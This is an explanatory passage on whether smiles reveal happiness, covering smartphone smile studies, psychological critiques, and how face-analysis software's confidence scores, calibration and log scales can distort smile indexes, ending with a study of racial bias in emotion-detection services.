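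Mood Meter, the Smile Index and the Google study all found more smiling at weekends, despite their very different cameras and crowds, so the pattern is almost certainly real. Surveys find that people also feel better at weekends. But smiling and happiness could rise together for separate reasons. A man might feel better on Saturday because he has slept late, and smile more because his children are at home. Both would then rise at weekends even if his smiles were a poor measure of how he felt.

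### Steps, light and differences between people

Poh and colleagues also looked for links between smiling and daily habits, using fitness-tracker data from 217 participants over a total of 1,387 days. They used a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that gives each person their own baseline. On days when people took about 4,900 more steps, their smile score was 0.043 higher (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.085). On days when their light exposure was about 1,200 lux higher, their score was 0.038 higher. Sleep, screen time and the number of phone unlocks were not significantly associated with smile score.

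These effects are small. The standardised difference in smiling between each person's most and least active days was 0.235. If such differences follow a bell curve, about 59% of people smiled more on their most active day, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The lower end of the interval for steps is close to zero, and the model tested nine predictors, so the result for steps could easily be a fluke.

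The result for light is statistically firmer but has another possible explanation. People squint in bright sunlight, which narrows their eyes and lifts their cheeks much as a strong smile does. Light also changes the image the model receives. Poh and colleagues excluded underexposed frames, but this would not remove well-lit frames of people squinting.

Some of the results Poh and colleagues report do not fit the method they describe. Subtracting each person's own average from their daily scores removes differences in average score between people. A participant with scores of −2, −1 and 0 and another with −6, −5 and −4 would both end up with −1, 0 and 1. Yet they report that women scored 0.274 higher than men, and that people's baselines had a variance of 0.763. Scores centred on each person's average could not produce differences of that size.

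The most likely explanation is that they used centred scores for the weekly and hourly patterns, but used scores scaled across the whole sample for the regression. The total variance would then be about 1, and roughly three-quarters of it would come from lasting differences between people. They have released the daily data, so other researchers can check this.

If this reading is right, a person's smile score depends much more on who they are than on the kind of day they are having. Poh and colleagues describe the differences in baseline as differences in well-being, but these differences could also come from the shape of a person's mouth at rest or the angle they hold their phone at. Distinguishing these explanations would require the participants' own reports of how happy they were.

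The researchers concede several other limits. All the participants were American, and display rules may differ elsewhere. There was no separate score for Duchenne smiles, though the researchers doubt that this matters much. They also warn that others could use the technology for surveillance or manipulation. They did not know what was on the screen. This weakens their argument that people alone with a phone have little reason to smile politely, since someone could be on a video call with their boss.

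### Smiles at a funny video

*Incorporating Objective Behavioral and Biological Measures* (Lau, Swords et al., 2026) describes a trial of a meditation app for people with symptoms of depression, run by researchers at MIT and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. A cartoon teddy bear on the participant's phone asked for permission to turn on the camera, then played a funny video about babies that lasted about a minute. Software measured the participant's facial action units during the video. Afterwards, the participant rated how funny the video was, from 0 to 3.

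Participants also filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about eight symptoms of depression with a total score from 0 to 24. *Designing an Affective Mobile Probe to Measure Smile Dynamics in Depression* (Hidalgo Julia, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) compared these scores with 684 participants' reactions to the videos, using 2,702 observations over 16 weeks. It used the strongest Duchenne smile that each person gave to a video they liked. People with stronger smiles tended to have fewer symptoms. The same person also tended to have fewer symptoms at times when their smile was stronger.

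This evidence differs from Google's partly because the researchers knew what people were looking at. In the Google study, one participant might have a blank face while reading a bank statement, and another while watching a comedian she normally loves. Only the second blank face suggests that something is wrong, but Poh and colleagues could not tell the two cases apart. When everyone watches similar funny videos, differences between their faces depend more on the people and less on what they are watching.

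The participants' ratings help in a similar way. Someone who doesn't smile at a video may be depressed or may just find it unfunny. Hidalgo Julia and colleagues concentrated on videos that people liked, which excluded many cases where the viewer just wasn't amused. Because the same people answered the PHQ-8, the researchers could test the link between smiles and symptoms within individuals instead of relying on averages from a survey of other people.

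The result concerns how strongly people react to something pleasant, which matters because depression often dulls pleasure. It does not show that the number of smiles people make during an ordinary day measures their happiness, which is the claim behind a smile index. The PHQ-8 also measures symptoms of depression, and a person can have few of these without being especially happy.

The participants also differed from the general public. All of them had at least mild symptoms when they applied, and three-quarters were women. Lau and colleagues report that only 1,156 of the 52,052 people who began the screening questionnaire entered the trial, and that those with worse symptoms were less likely to complete the first round of tasks.

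*Identifying Vocal and Facial Biomarkers of Depression in Large-Scale Remote Recordings* (Hidalgo Julia, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) analyzed videos from the same trial in which participants talked for 90 seconds about a recent emotional experience, pleasant or unpleasant. Again, more smiling went with fewer symptoms, both between people and within the same person over time.

The researchers then tried to predict PHQ-8 scores that they had not used to train their models. Guessing the average of each participant's other scores gave a typical error of 2.47 points. A model that also used facial measurements had an error of 2.45, almost no improvement.

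The task was harder without earlier scores from the same person. Guessing the group's average for everyone gave an error of 3.79 points, and a model that combined people's faces, voices and words reduced this only to 3.63. An app would also have no earlier scores for a new user, and it would have only the face to analyze.

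## The case that a smile does not reveal what a person feels

Two groups of psychologists argue that a smile is poor evidence of happiness, and people often confuse their arguments. Lisa Feldman Barrett and her co-authors think that faces vary too much between people and situations for anyone to read an emotion from the face alone, but their view leaves open that smiles express happiness in some settings. Alan Fridlund and Carlos Crivelli make the more radical argument that people smile to influence one another, whatever they feel. If they are right, a smile index may mostly measure how much company people have.

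### Four tests for inferring happiness from a smile

Someone who concludes from a smile that a person is happy is making what Barrett and colleagues call a reverse inference, from a visible movement to a feeling. The observer needs to know how likely a smiling person is to be happy, or p(happiness | smile). Laboratory studies usually measure p(smile | happiness) instead, because researchers try to make people happy and then watch their faces. These probabilities can differ greatly, just as most professional basketball players are tall but very few tall people play professional basketball.

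Barrett and colleagues set four tests for inferring happiness from a smile. Reliability means that happy people usually smile. If they smile 70% to 90% of the time, that counts as strong support, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. Someone who smiled constantly would pass this test, so they also require specificity, which means that people smile mainly when they are happy and less readily when they are embarrassed or confused. Generalisability means that the same pattern appears in other studies, outside the laboratory and in other cultures. Validity requires independent evidence that the people who smile are happy.

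If a woman is happy in 50 of 100 moments, and smiles in 15 of those and 5 of the others, her reliability (the share of happy moments in which she smiles) is only 30%. That is weak, yet 15 of her 20 smiles, or 75%, occur when she is happy. If she then takes a job in a shop, she might smile politely and so smile in 15 of the other moments instead of 5. Her reliability would still be 30%, but a smile would no longer be evidence of her mood. Specificity, which measures how rarely she smiles when she isn't happy, therefore matters at least as much as reliability for inferring happiness from smiles.

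Barrett and colleagues found that people smile when happy more often than chance would explain, but that across the six emotions they reviewed, the link between feelings and their supposed expressions was weak by their cut-offs. They could not give an overall figure for specificity because most studies do not report how often the expected face appeared without the emotion.

There is little evidence on whether people in different cultures make the same face when they are happy. In two studies, one of students in Canada and Gabon and the other of students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States, participants posed the faces they believed they made when happy. Their poses gave weak to moderate support to the idea of a standard happy face. Ekman also asked Fore people in Papua New Guinea to show how they would look in various stories. American students who watched videos of nine of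 them identified the happy poses 73% of the time, more often than the poses for any other emotion. But a pose shows what someone believes a happy face looks like, which may differ from the face they make when happy. Barrett and colleagues found no study that systematically measured the spontaneous faces of people in small, remote communities during emotional events.

Babies should be a good test, because they cannot adjust their faces to suit social rules. Barrett and colleagues judged that the research on infants and toddlers did not support the claim that they reliably make a particular face when they feel a particular emotion, or that they make it only then. However, the researchers in these studies had to guess what the babies were feeling. One team took away a baby's biscuit and interpreted the resulting scowl as anger, but decided years later that such faces showed distress more generally.

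Validity is the hardest criterion to meet. Barrett and colleagues would prefer evidence of emotion that does not depend on anyone's opinion, and even a happiness survey could not provide that. A smile index could still be useful if it met the lower standard of agreeing closely with people's own reports.

The review advises calling a smile a smile, not an expression of happiness, unless the evidence passes all four tests. The makers of MIT's Mood Meter wanted to name it "Smile meter", which would have followed this advice. Barrett and colleagues worried about companies that went further, and they quote Microsoft's website, which in 2018 described emotions as "universally communicated with particular facial expressions".

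The critics argue that a smile's meaning depends on its context, which a cropped image leaves out. They do not claim that faces are meaningless or that basic emotion theory is false. Some defenders of emotional expressions partly agree. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Tracy of the University of British Columbia and others replied that most scientists consider facial expressions meaningful even without a one-to-one match to six emotions. They proposed also measuring voices, head movements and posture. Their reply defends the study of expressions, but it offers little support for smile detectors, which analyze only the face.

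### What professional actors do with their faces

Barrett's group then studied professional actors. In Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements*, Barrett said that researchers encourage stereotypes when they tell ordinary people that a cousin has died and ask for a sad face. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) used 604 photographs from two books by Howard Schatz, who had given actors detailed scenes to play. In one scene, a biker leaves a bar just as a Porsche backs into his Harley.

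A group of 839 people read the scenes without seeing the photographs, and rated how strongly each scene evoked 13 emotions. Le Mau and colleagues assigned every scene to its highest-rated emotion, which gave them 64 scenes of happiness. Three expert coders listed the action units in each photograph. The researchers then compared each actor's face with the face that basic emotion theorists expect:

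match score = 2 × (action units that both faces share) ÷ (total action units in the two faces)

The simplest version of the expected happy face is AU6 with AU12. If an actor shows both and also parts her lips (AU25), her face has three units and the expected face has two, for a total of five. The two shared units are counted once for each face, so her score is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. If she leaves out AU6, the score drops to 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5.

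Happiness had a moderate median match score of 0.50, higher than most of the other emotions. Only happiness, fear and surprise showed both moderate reliability and moderate specificity. Even so, at least 48% of the poses that matched the happy face came from scenes that evoked some other emotion. The average rate of such mismatches across the emotions rose from 58% to 77% in an analysis of only the 444 most intense scenes, perhaps because intense scenes tend to evoke several emotions at once.

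These figures probably understate how informative smiles are. A score of 0.4 counted as a match, and a face can reach that without smiling. For example, an actor who lowers his brows (AU4), raises his cheeks (AU6) and tightens his eyelids (AU7) shares one unit with the simplest happy face. The two faces have five units in total, and the shared unit counts once for each face, so the score is two fifths, or 0.4. The study also counted a smile of pride as a mistake. In one group of similar scenes, which evoked happiness, interest, pride and surprise, the actors tended to combine raised lip corners (AU12) with movements around the eyes. Confusing happiness with pride would matter little for a smile index, because both usually feel good, but confusing happiness with embarrassment would matter much more.

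The researchers also tested how context changes what people see in a face. Some new participants rated the photographs alone, and others rated each photograph together with its scene. The second group relied more on the scene than on the face. Their ratings had a median correlation of 0.84 with ratings of the scene alone and 0.66 with ratings of the face alone.

The actors were pretending, and nobody recorded what they felt. The study is therefore good evidence that skilled performers do not rely on a single expression to portray happiness, but it cannot show how often people smile when they are really happy.

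### Smiles as tools for influencing people

Fridlund and Crivelli's approach, the behavioural ecology view, comes from the study of animals. According to *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, biologists such as Niko Tinbergen and Konrad Lorenz treated animal displays as automatic reactions in the 1950s and 1960s. The red belly of a male stickleback, for instance, provoked other males to attack. In the 1970s, biologists found that displays were more flexible and depended on who was watching. They reasoned that an animal would not survive for long if it kept sending signals that harmed it.

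On this view, people smile for social purposes, such as to greet a neighbour, reassure a patient or soften a criticism. They may also be happy, but the purpose of the smile is not to show it. In Sheldon and colleagues' honest-signal theory, smiles are also signals that benefit the smiler, but they signal a good mood.

Young (2018), in *A radical new theory proposes that facial expressions are not emotional displays*, traces the earliest evidence to a bowling alley. A bowler who gets a strike should be happiest as the pins fall, while she still has her back to her friends. Kraut and Johnston (1979), in *Social and emotional messages of smiling*, watched bowlers roll 1,793 balls and found that they often smiled while looking at or talking to other people, but not necessarily after a strike or a spare. In a second study, of 166 balls, bowlers rarely smiled while facing the pins but often did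 when facing their friends.

Later researchers repeated the comparison with sports fans and Olympic champions. Crivelli, Carrera and Fernández-Dols (2014), in *Are smiles a sign of happiness?*, bring the results together:

| People observed | Smiling while interacting | Smiling while not interacting |
|---|---|---|
| Bowlers (1979) | 42% | 4% |
| Ice hockey fans (1979) | 27% | 12% |
| Pedestrians (1979) | 62% | 12% |
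| Bowlers after a strike (2003) | 78% | 9% |
| Football fans after a goal (2003) | 70% | 7% |
| Olympic gold medallists at the ceremony (1995) | up to 76% | 3% to 10% |

The most striking case is the medallists, who smiled for much of the time while receiving their medals or greeting the crowd, but for only 10% of the time while waiting behind the podium and 3% while listening to the national anthem. Some later recalled being about equally happy throughout. These recollections are the weak point in the evidence, because champions may remember the whole ceremony as happy even if their happiness varied.

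Kraut and Johnston's results also suggest that emotion has some effect on smiling. Hockey fans smiled more after events that favoured their team, and pedestrians smiled slightly more in nice weather. Being with other people had a much larger effect.

### Judo winners

David Matsumoto and Bob Willingham challenged these findings with photographs of judo fighters at the 2004 Olympics in Athens. Of 40 fighters who had just won a gold- or bronze-medal match, 29 (73%) showed a Duchenne smile. Matsumoto and Willingham argued that the first expression after a win comes too soon for the social setting to affect it. Matsumoto later wrote that the study had closed a gap in research that had relied on laboratory experiments.

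Crivelli and colleagues objected that a sports photographer had taken the pictures with no system for choosing the moments, and had reason to photograph athletes when they smiled. They therefore filmed 55 winners at a Spanish championship for fighters under 23, and coded each face frame by frame for the first seven seconds after victory. Only 13 fighters smiled, and 8 (15%) gave a Duchenne smile, all while gesturing to the audience. In a second study, of 119 fighters who had won instantly in international competitions, 25 (21%) gave a Duchenne smile, and interaction with the audience was again the best predictor.

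This is good evidence that people can be very happy without smiling, but weaker evidence that happiness has nothing to do with the smiles that did occur. In the Spanish study, 7 of the 26 medal winners (27%) gave a Duchenne smile, compared with 1 of the 29 winners of preliminary matches (3%), who presumably felt less joy at reaching the next round than the others felt at winning a medal.

The researchers also counted a fighter as interacting with the audience only if he gestured to it with his arms and hands, and they included signs of triumph among these gestures. But joy may make a fighter punch the air. If it also makes him smile, gestures and smiles will occur together even if the audience causes neither. And 46 of the 55 fighters had their mouths open, as people do when they are out of breath, so heavy breathing may have kept some of them from smiling.

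### Watching a film with an imagined friend

Observations of sports crowds don't show how people behave alone, when politeness should matter least. Fridlund (1991), in *Sociality of Solitary Smiling*, showed 64 students a 13-minute video of babies, a dog, sea otters and a comedy sketch. A quarter of the students came and watched alone. The others each brought a friend. Some of these students watched alone, believing that their friend was taking psychological tests down the hall. Others also watched alone, but believed that their friend was watching the same video in another room. The rest watched beside their friend.

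Electrodes on the students' cheeks measured the activity of the zygomaticus major, the muscle behind AU12. Fridlund told the students the electrodes were recording brain waves, and stuck extra ones on their heads and hands to make this more convincing. The students later rated how happy they had felt during the video. The table gives the averages, with muscle activity converted back from the logarithms that Fridlund analysed.

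| Viewing condition | Left cheek (microvolts) | Right cheek (microvolts) | Happiness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 15 | 20 | 58.1 |
| Friend thought to be taking tests | 18 | 20 | 60.8 |
| Friend thought to be watching elsewhere | 27 | 26 | 53.6 |
| Friend in the room | 27 | 27 | 65.4 |

In an experiment by Fridlund, students who only imagined a friend watching smiled about as much as those with a friend beside them, and more than those who had come alone. The students who imagined a friend reported the least happiness of the four groups, though the differences in happiness could easily be due to chance. When Fridlund described the experiment to 24 undergraduates and 5 graduate students who studied emotion, both sets of students expected smiling and happiness to rise together.

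This matters for smile indexes because Ekman, in his film experiment, and Google, in its smartphone study, both assumed that people have little reason to smile politely when alone. If Fridlund is right, someone reading a message from her sister is not really alone, and her smile may be meant for her sister.

However, the experiment is small. The cleanest comparison is between the two groups who arrived with a friend but watched alone, since they differed only in what they thought the friend was doing. Their smiling did not differ significantly. Smiling and happiness may also have been linked, even though the experiment found no significant link. Fridlund's test statistics imply that happiness ratings shared about 5% of their variation with smiling, a correlation of roughly 0.2, which a sample of 64 would often fail to detect. Viewing condition accounted for about 16% of the variation in smiling,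 so company still mattered more.

Fridlund also cites an earlier study in which people sat alone and watched a monkey, a dog and an ocean scene. They reported the same happiness for all three, but smiled a good deal at the animals and hardly at all at the ocean. An app that measured happiness by smiles would largely miss the happiness they reported while watching the ocean.

### Smiling when frustrated

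The studies of winners show that people can be happy without smiling. People also smile when they are unhappy. Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) asked participants to act out frustration, and in 90% of cases they did not smile. When the researchers frustrated people for real, with an online form that lost their answers, 90% smiled, even though they reported being very frustrated.

A smile index would therefore count some moments of frustration as happy ones. Software trained on recordings of actors would have had little chance to learn that frustrated people smile, because people seldom smile when they act frustrated.

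But Hoque, McDuff and Picard trained software to distinguish frustrated smiles from smiles at a cute video by how they developed over time, and it was 92% accurate. So a smile may contain more information about feeling than a still photograph captures. Still, distinguishing two kinds of smile in a laboratory is much easier than sorting all the smiles of an ordinary day.

### Hidden, mixed and shared feelings

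Defenders of the link between smiles and happiness can reply that the happy people who did not smile were hiding their happiness. Display rules make this plausible during a national anthem, when grinning might seem disrespectful. It is less plausible for medallists waiting behind the podium, and hardly plausible for Fridlund's students. The students who came alone smiled least, though no rule forbids smiling at a baby video when alone.

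A better reply is that winners feel several things at once. A judo fighter who has just won may be relieved, exhausted and in pain as well as happy, and may smile only once joy has displaced the other feelings. Crivelli and colleagues asked 20 medallists about 16 feelings, including pride and surprise, but between 2 and 30 minutes after the final matches. Answers given that late cannot show what a fighter felt a few seconds after winning.

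The most important reply is that a smile prompted by company can also express a feeling. A woman who turns from the pins to her friends may smile both because they are there and because she is delighted with her strike. Fridlund accepts part of this. All four groups of students enjoyed the video about equally, so enjoyment may have started their smiles while company made them stronger. The experiment shows that people can smile more without being happier, which is a problem for anyone who uses smiles to compare the happiness of people with different amounts of company. It does not show that the happiest students would have smiled just as much at a dull video.

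Many researchers now hold a mix of the two positions. The 2026 paper *Spontaneous facial expressivity predicts real-world social network size and richness* describes the evidence that faces correspond to feelings as weak. It adopts the behavioural ecology view as a working assumption, but allows that faces may also convey emotion.

### Observations that would separate the views

A better experiment would vary enjoyment and company separately. Some people would watch a funny film and others a dull one, half of each group with a friend and half alone, and everyone would report their feelings every minute. If smiles express happiness, people should smile more at the funny film even when they are alone, and company should increase smiling only to the extent that it makes the film more enjoyable. If smiles are social tools, people should smile more in company even when they feel no happier, and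 a funny film should do little to make someone smile who is alone and not thinking of anyone. If the film and the company each increase smiling, both views are partly right.

The theory is hard to test because researchers can't be sure that a person who is alone has nobody in mind. Fridlund suggests that even the students who came alone may have been thinking of an absent friend or of the experimenter. If every solitary smile can have an imaginary audience, no observation could count against the theory. To test it, researchers would have to ask people whom they were thinking about, and accept in advance that smiles without an audience, real or imagined, would be evidence for the rival view.

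If happy people are masking a smile, electrodes should detect it, because they can pick up muscle activity too slight to see. AU12 should start to appear, and other muscles should pull against it. If a person reports great happiness while their face stays slack, masking would be hard to accept as the explanation.

To test Barrett's view against Fridlund and Crivelli's, researchers need to know the situation as well as the face. If Barrett is right that a smile's meaning depends on context, seeing the smile should help someone who knows the context guess what the person feels. If Fridlund and Crivelli are right, the smile should be a better guide to what the person does next than to what they feel. For example, when two strangers collide in a doorway and one of them smiles, the smile should predict an apology better than it predicts a good mood.

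## What a smile detector's confidence score measures

Even if people smiled only when they were happy, a smile index would need a number that rises when they smile more often or more broadly. A confidence score instead measures the software's confidence in its label, so it can be high when the label is "not smiling".

### Amazon's two fields

Rekognition, a service from Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, returns the label and the confidence in separate fields, so a value of "false" with a confidence of 98 out of 100 means the face is almost certainly not smiling. If the imaginary phone app averages the confidence field and ignores the value, it will count that face as almost maximally happy.

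The table shows hypothetical results for four photographs. The last column gives the chance that the face is smiling, which is the confidence if the value is true and 100 minus the confidence if it is false.

| Photograph | Value | Confidence | Chance of a smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laughing at breakfast | true | 96 | 96 |
| Reading on the train | false | 98 | 2 |
| Working at a desk | false | 97 | 3 |
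| Half-smiling in a dim bar | true | 55 | 55 |

The confidence scores average 86.5, but the chances of a smile average 39. Four blank faces scored at 98 confidence each would give an average of 98, so the app would show a day without smiles as its owner's happiest.

The last column assumes that confidence is a probability. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* define it as "the probability that a given prediction is correct", although that answer is about objects and scenes rather than faces. Google's ML Kit detector avoids the problem with the two fields by giving one number for how likely a face is to be smiling, so an unsmiling face gets a low number.

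Rekognition also reports a confidence score for the box around each face. According to AWS, this score measures confidence that the box contains a face. A programmer who mistakenly averaged it instead of the smile score would be measuring how easily the software finds the owner's face.

None of these numbers measures a feeling. AWS's *Emotion*, the reference page for Rekognition's emotion labels, forbids uses that violate the European Union's AI Act and repeats Amazon's warning that a prediction is "not a determination of the person's internal emotional state". It gives the example of someone who pretends to look sad. The page for the smile result has no such warning, though a smile is at least as easy to fake as a sad face. Amazon's FAQs say customers can use its video analysis of faces to "easily track user sentiment over time", which is hard to reconcile with the warning unless "sentiment"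 means only how people look.

### Calibration

A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 1,000 labels a confidence of 90%, about 900 of them should be correct. A fairly accurate detector can still be poorly calibrated. For example, a detector that is right about 90% of faces but gives every label a confidence of 99% is overconfident.

Calibration also depends on which pictures the detector sees. Poh and colleagues trained their network on images of which 47.1% showed a smile. Suppose it is perfectly calibrated on such images, so that 90% of the faces it scores at 0.9 are smiling. Then suppose that only 3% of the faces in a set of phone clips are smiling, and that smiling and unsmiling faces otherwise look much as they did in training. Bayes' rule, which shows how a probability changes with the starting rate, gives the new odds for a face with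 a score of 0.9:

odds of a smile = (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.03 ÷ 0.97) ÷ (0.471 ÷ 0.529) ≈ 0.31

Odds of 0.31 to 1 are a probability of about 24%, so a face that scores 0.9 on the phone would probably not be smiling, even though a face with the same score in the training images probably would be. A developer can correct for this by asking people to label a sample of the phone images and rescaling the scores to match.

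The same caution applies to general-purpose multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. If a user asks whether a face is smiling and requests a confidence score, the model may output "95%". The model generates that figure as text, so a developer would have to compare many such figures with human labels before treating them as probabilities.

### Why confidence is a poor measure of intensity

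Researchers have often used a detector's confidence as a substitute for the strength of an expression. *FERA 2017* (2017), which describes a competition in automated face analysis, explains that they do this because weaker facial movements are harder to classify. A faint smile should therefore get a lower score than a broad one.

In *A New Perspective on Smiling and Laughter Detection* (2024), the software mostly mistook the faintest smiles for no expression. *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* reports that people recognised emotions more accurately in expressions they judged more intense.

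Once a smile is obvious, the score has little room to rise. A detector might give 0.98 to an ordinary smile and 0.99 to a helpless laugh, because both are almost certainly smiles. Picture quality also affects the score. Amazon's FAQs list blur, lighting and the angle of the head among the factors that can affect Rekognition's results on video, and AWS's *DetectFaces* adds that the software may miss a partly hidden face or detect it with lower confidence. A faint smile in daylight might therefore score 0.9 while a broad grin across a dark restaurant table scores 0.6.

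In *Estimating smile intensity*, Girard, Cohn and De la Torre (2015) tested the use of a detector's confidence score as a measure of smile intensity and called it "flawed in practice as well as in theory". They compared detectors trained only to tell smiles from non-smiles with models trained on human ratings of smile intensity. The models trained on ratings estimated intensity better across several collections of faces. Those that sorted smiles into levels of intensity even outperformed the detectors at deciding whether a smile was present.

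However, someone has to rate all those smiles. *Dynamics of facial actions for assessing smile genuineness* acknowledges that such models work better but still uses a yes-or-no detector, because intensity ratings are hard to collect and prone to error. This was reasonable for a study that needed to find when each smile in a video began, peaked and faded, since the score only had to rise and fall with the smile within one recording. A smile index compares different days, rooms and people, so the score would have to mean the same thing in all of them.

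Some commercial software is designed to measure intensity. FaceReader, which is sold to researchers, grades each action unit from 0 (no movement) to 1 (the maximum). *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader* (Skiendziel, Rösch and Schultheiss, 2019) compared version 7 with human coders and found moderate agreement overall. AU12 and AU6 were not among the five action units with the best results.

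### Joy scores and lip corners

*Association of intensity and dominance of CEOs’ smiles with corporate performance* uses the joy score from FACET, another commercial program, as "smile intensity", although the score measures the odds that an expert coder would call the face joyful. The scale is logarithmic. At a score of 1, the coder is 10 times as likely to call the face joyful as not joyful, and at a score of 2, 100 times as likely (probabilities of about 91% and 99%). A chief executive who scores 2 is therefore more likely to be judged joyful than one who scores 1, but is not necessarily smiling twice as strongly.

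Calling the score "joy" does not make it a much better measure of what a person feels. In *Discrimination between smiling faces*, Del Líbano, Calvo and colleagues combined the smiling mouths of 24 people with the eyes from the same people's other posed expressions, such as anger, fear and neutrality. They varied the eyes in steps of 10%, from fully happy to fully unhappy or neutral. One hundred students judged whether the faces looked happy, and FACET software scored the same images for joy.

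FACET's joy score correlated at 0.86 with its own measure of AU12. The students' judgements correlated with AU12 at only 0.48, so the students relied less on the mouth. They were already less likely to call a face happy when its eyes were halfway from happy to neutral, but FACET's joy scores for smiles with neutral eyes never differed significantly from its scores for full happy faces.

The result shows that a score called "joy" can depend largely on the position of the lips. It does not necessarily mean that the students were better at detecting happiness. The faces were posed and partly artificial, so there was no real feeling to detect, and earlier evidence from Girard and colleagues suggests that people trust smiling eyes too much.

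### The logarithm in Google's study

Poh and colleagues measured smile intensity by the logarithm of the smile probability because the raw probabilities were skewed. Most were very low and a few were high, since people seldom smile at their phones. Taking logarithms brought the distribution close to a bell curve. They also argued that a continuous score would reveal subtle daily rhythms better than a count of smiles.

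Taking the logarithm gives more weight to differences between low probabilities. With base-10 logarithms, a rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 1 to the score, as does a rise from 0.1 to 1. A rise from 0.5, where a smile is as likely as not, to 1, where it is certain, adds only about 0.3. Scores can therefore differ more between two faces that are almost certainly not smiling than between a possible smile and a definite one.

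Suppose that on day A a woman's phone records 99 clips with a smile probability of 0.001 and one, when her son calls, with a probability of 0.99. On day B it records 100 clips with a probability of 0.002. The average scores are:

day A: (99 × log 0.001 + log 0.99) ÷ 100 ≈ −2.97

day B: (100 × log 0.002) ÷ 100 ≈ −2.70

Day B scores higher, although it contains no likely smile. Averaging the probabilities instead would reverse the order, giving about 0.011 for day A and 0.002 for day B. On the logarithmic scale, day A would need about ten clear smiles to match day B's score. Using a different base for the logarithm would change the scores but not their order, and day B would also score higher on the logarithmic odds that FACET uses.

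A face's score might rise from 0.001 to 0.002 because the person lifts the corners of her mouth very slightly, which would be useful information. It might also rise because she is holding the phone lower or sitting near a window. Google's weekly pattern matches survey answers about smiling, but this doesn't show how much of the pattern comes from visible smiles and how much from tiny changes in unsmiling faces.

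One test would be to count the clips with a probability above, say, 0.5 and see whether the same weekly pattern appears. Outsiders can't do this with the data Poh and colleagues released, because the file contains only one smile intensity value per person per day.

### When smiles are rare

Counting clips above a threshold again produces false alarms, which make up a larger share of the flagged clips as smiles get rarer. If 30 of 1,000 phone clips show a smile, and Poh and colleagues' network is right 90.8% of the time for both smiling and unsmiling faces, it will flag about 116 clips. Only 27 of those, or 23%, will show a smile.

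In the test images, 41.4% of faces were smiling, so the same error rates would mean that about 87% of flagged faces were actually smiling. The percentage would be lower on the phone because far fewer faces there would be smiling, not because the detector would be worse.

False alarms also make changes in smiling harder to detect. If the owner starts smiling twice as often, in 60 clips out of 1,000 instead of 30, the number of flagged clips rises only from 116 to 141, about a fifth. A small change in the false-alarm rate can also look like a change in smiling. If a new phone case casts a shadow that raises the rate from 9.2% to 10.2%, the count will rise as much as if the owner had smiled in 42 clips instead of 30.

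The assumption of equal accuracy may be too pessimistic. A blank face looking at a phone could be easier to classify than the unsmiling faces in a test set, which may include people talking or grimacing. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, about 74% of the flagged clips would be real smiles. To find out which figure is closer, researchers would have to label a sample of the phone clips and report missed smiles and false alarms separately. They could also raise the threshold, which would reduce false alarms but miss more faint smiles.

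### Accuracy tests of commercial software

Much of the independent testing of commercial face analysis concerns emotion recognition, in which a program has to choose between several emotions, a harder task than deciding whether someone is smiling. *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) tested FACET, FaceReader, Microsoft's emotion software and five other programs on 937 short videos.

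In about half the videos, people posed one of six emotions on request. In the rest, students reacted spontaneously to scenes from films and television. Fourteen human observers labelled the same videos and chose the expected emotion 72% of the time, while the programs averaged 54%. FACET did best with 62%, and CrowdEmotion's FaceVideo did worst with 48%. On posed faces the two best programs came close to the human observers, but most programs did worse on spontaneous ones.

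The spontaneous collection's creators decided which emotion each video showed by watching it, so a program could be scored as correct without matching what the student felt. The videos also had good lighting and showed faces from the front, conditions that a phone camera seldom gets in everyday use.

Average accuracy across six emotions understates how well this software detects smiles, because happy faces are usually the easiest to identify. Skiendziel and colleagues found that FaceReader 7 correctly identified 80% of posed emotions. They cite tests in which two earlier versions identified 96% of happy faces. The faces in their own test came from 80 young white adults, who used a mirror to copy reference photographs and repeated any expression that wasn't close enough.

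Other tests cited by Dupré and colleagues show that accuracy depends greatly on which faces are used. On standard posed photographs, FACET identified 97% of emotions and AFFDEX, a rival program, identified 73%. FACET's accuracy fell to 63% on videos of people imitating expressions. A forerunner of FACET identified 89% of intense, stereotypical expressions but only 21% of subtle ones, while people identified 88% of the intense expressions and 79% of the subtle ones. An app that records someone reading the news will capture many more subtle expressions than stereotypical ones.

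Dupré and colleagues also checked whether the programs were more confident when they were right. They measured the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For the human observers, they used the share who agreed on a label as the confidence. The humans scored close to 1, and every program scored significantly lower. Even a perfect score would not prove good calibration. A program that gave all its correct answers 70% confidence and all its wrong ones 60% would score 1, but its percentages would be badly off.

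These figures are out of date because companies have replaced or withdrawn much of the software, but they remain relevant to studies that used it. A newer audit suggests that the training data still deserve scrutiny. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) judged 41% of 761 images from AffectNet and RAF-DB to be posed. Both datasets are large collections of faces from the internet that are supposed to show natural expressions.

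That percentage is uncertain. Khan and Stinson counted a smile without AU6 as posed, although AU6 is a weak guide to whether a smile is sincere. They also sampled equal numbers of images for each emotion, so the percentage does not describe the full collections, in which happy faces are much more common. Their decision to count recognisable film actors and models against plain backgrounds as posed is harder to dispute. A detector that learns from such pictures may be less accurate on people who are not performing for a camera.

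### Different scores for similar smiles

A detector that scores some groups lower than others for the same smile would make those groups seem less happy. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) tested Face++ and Microsoft's Face API for such differences on photographs of professional basketball players. Both services attributed more negative emotions to Black players than to white ones.

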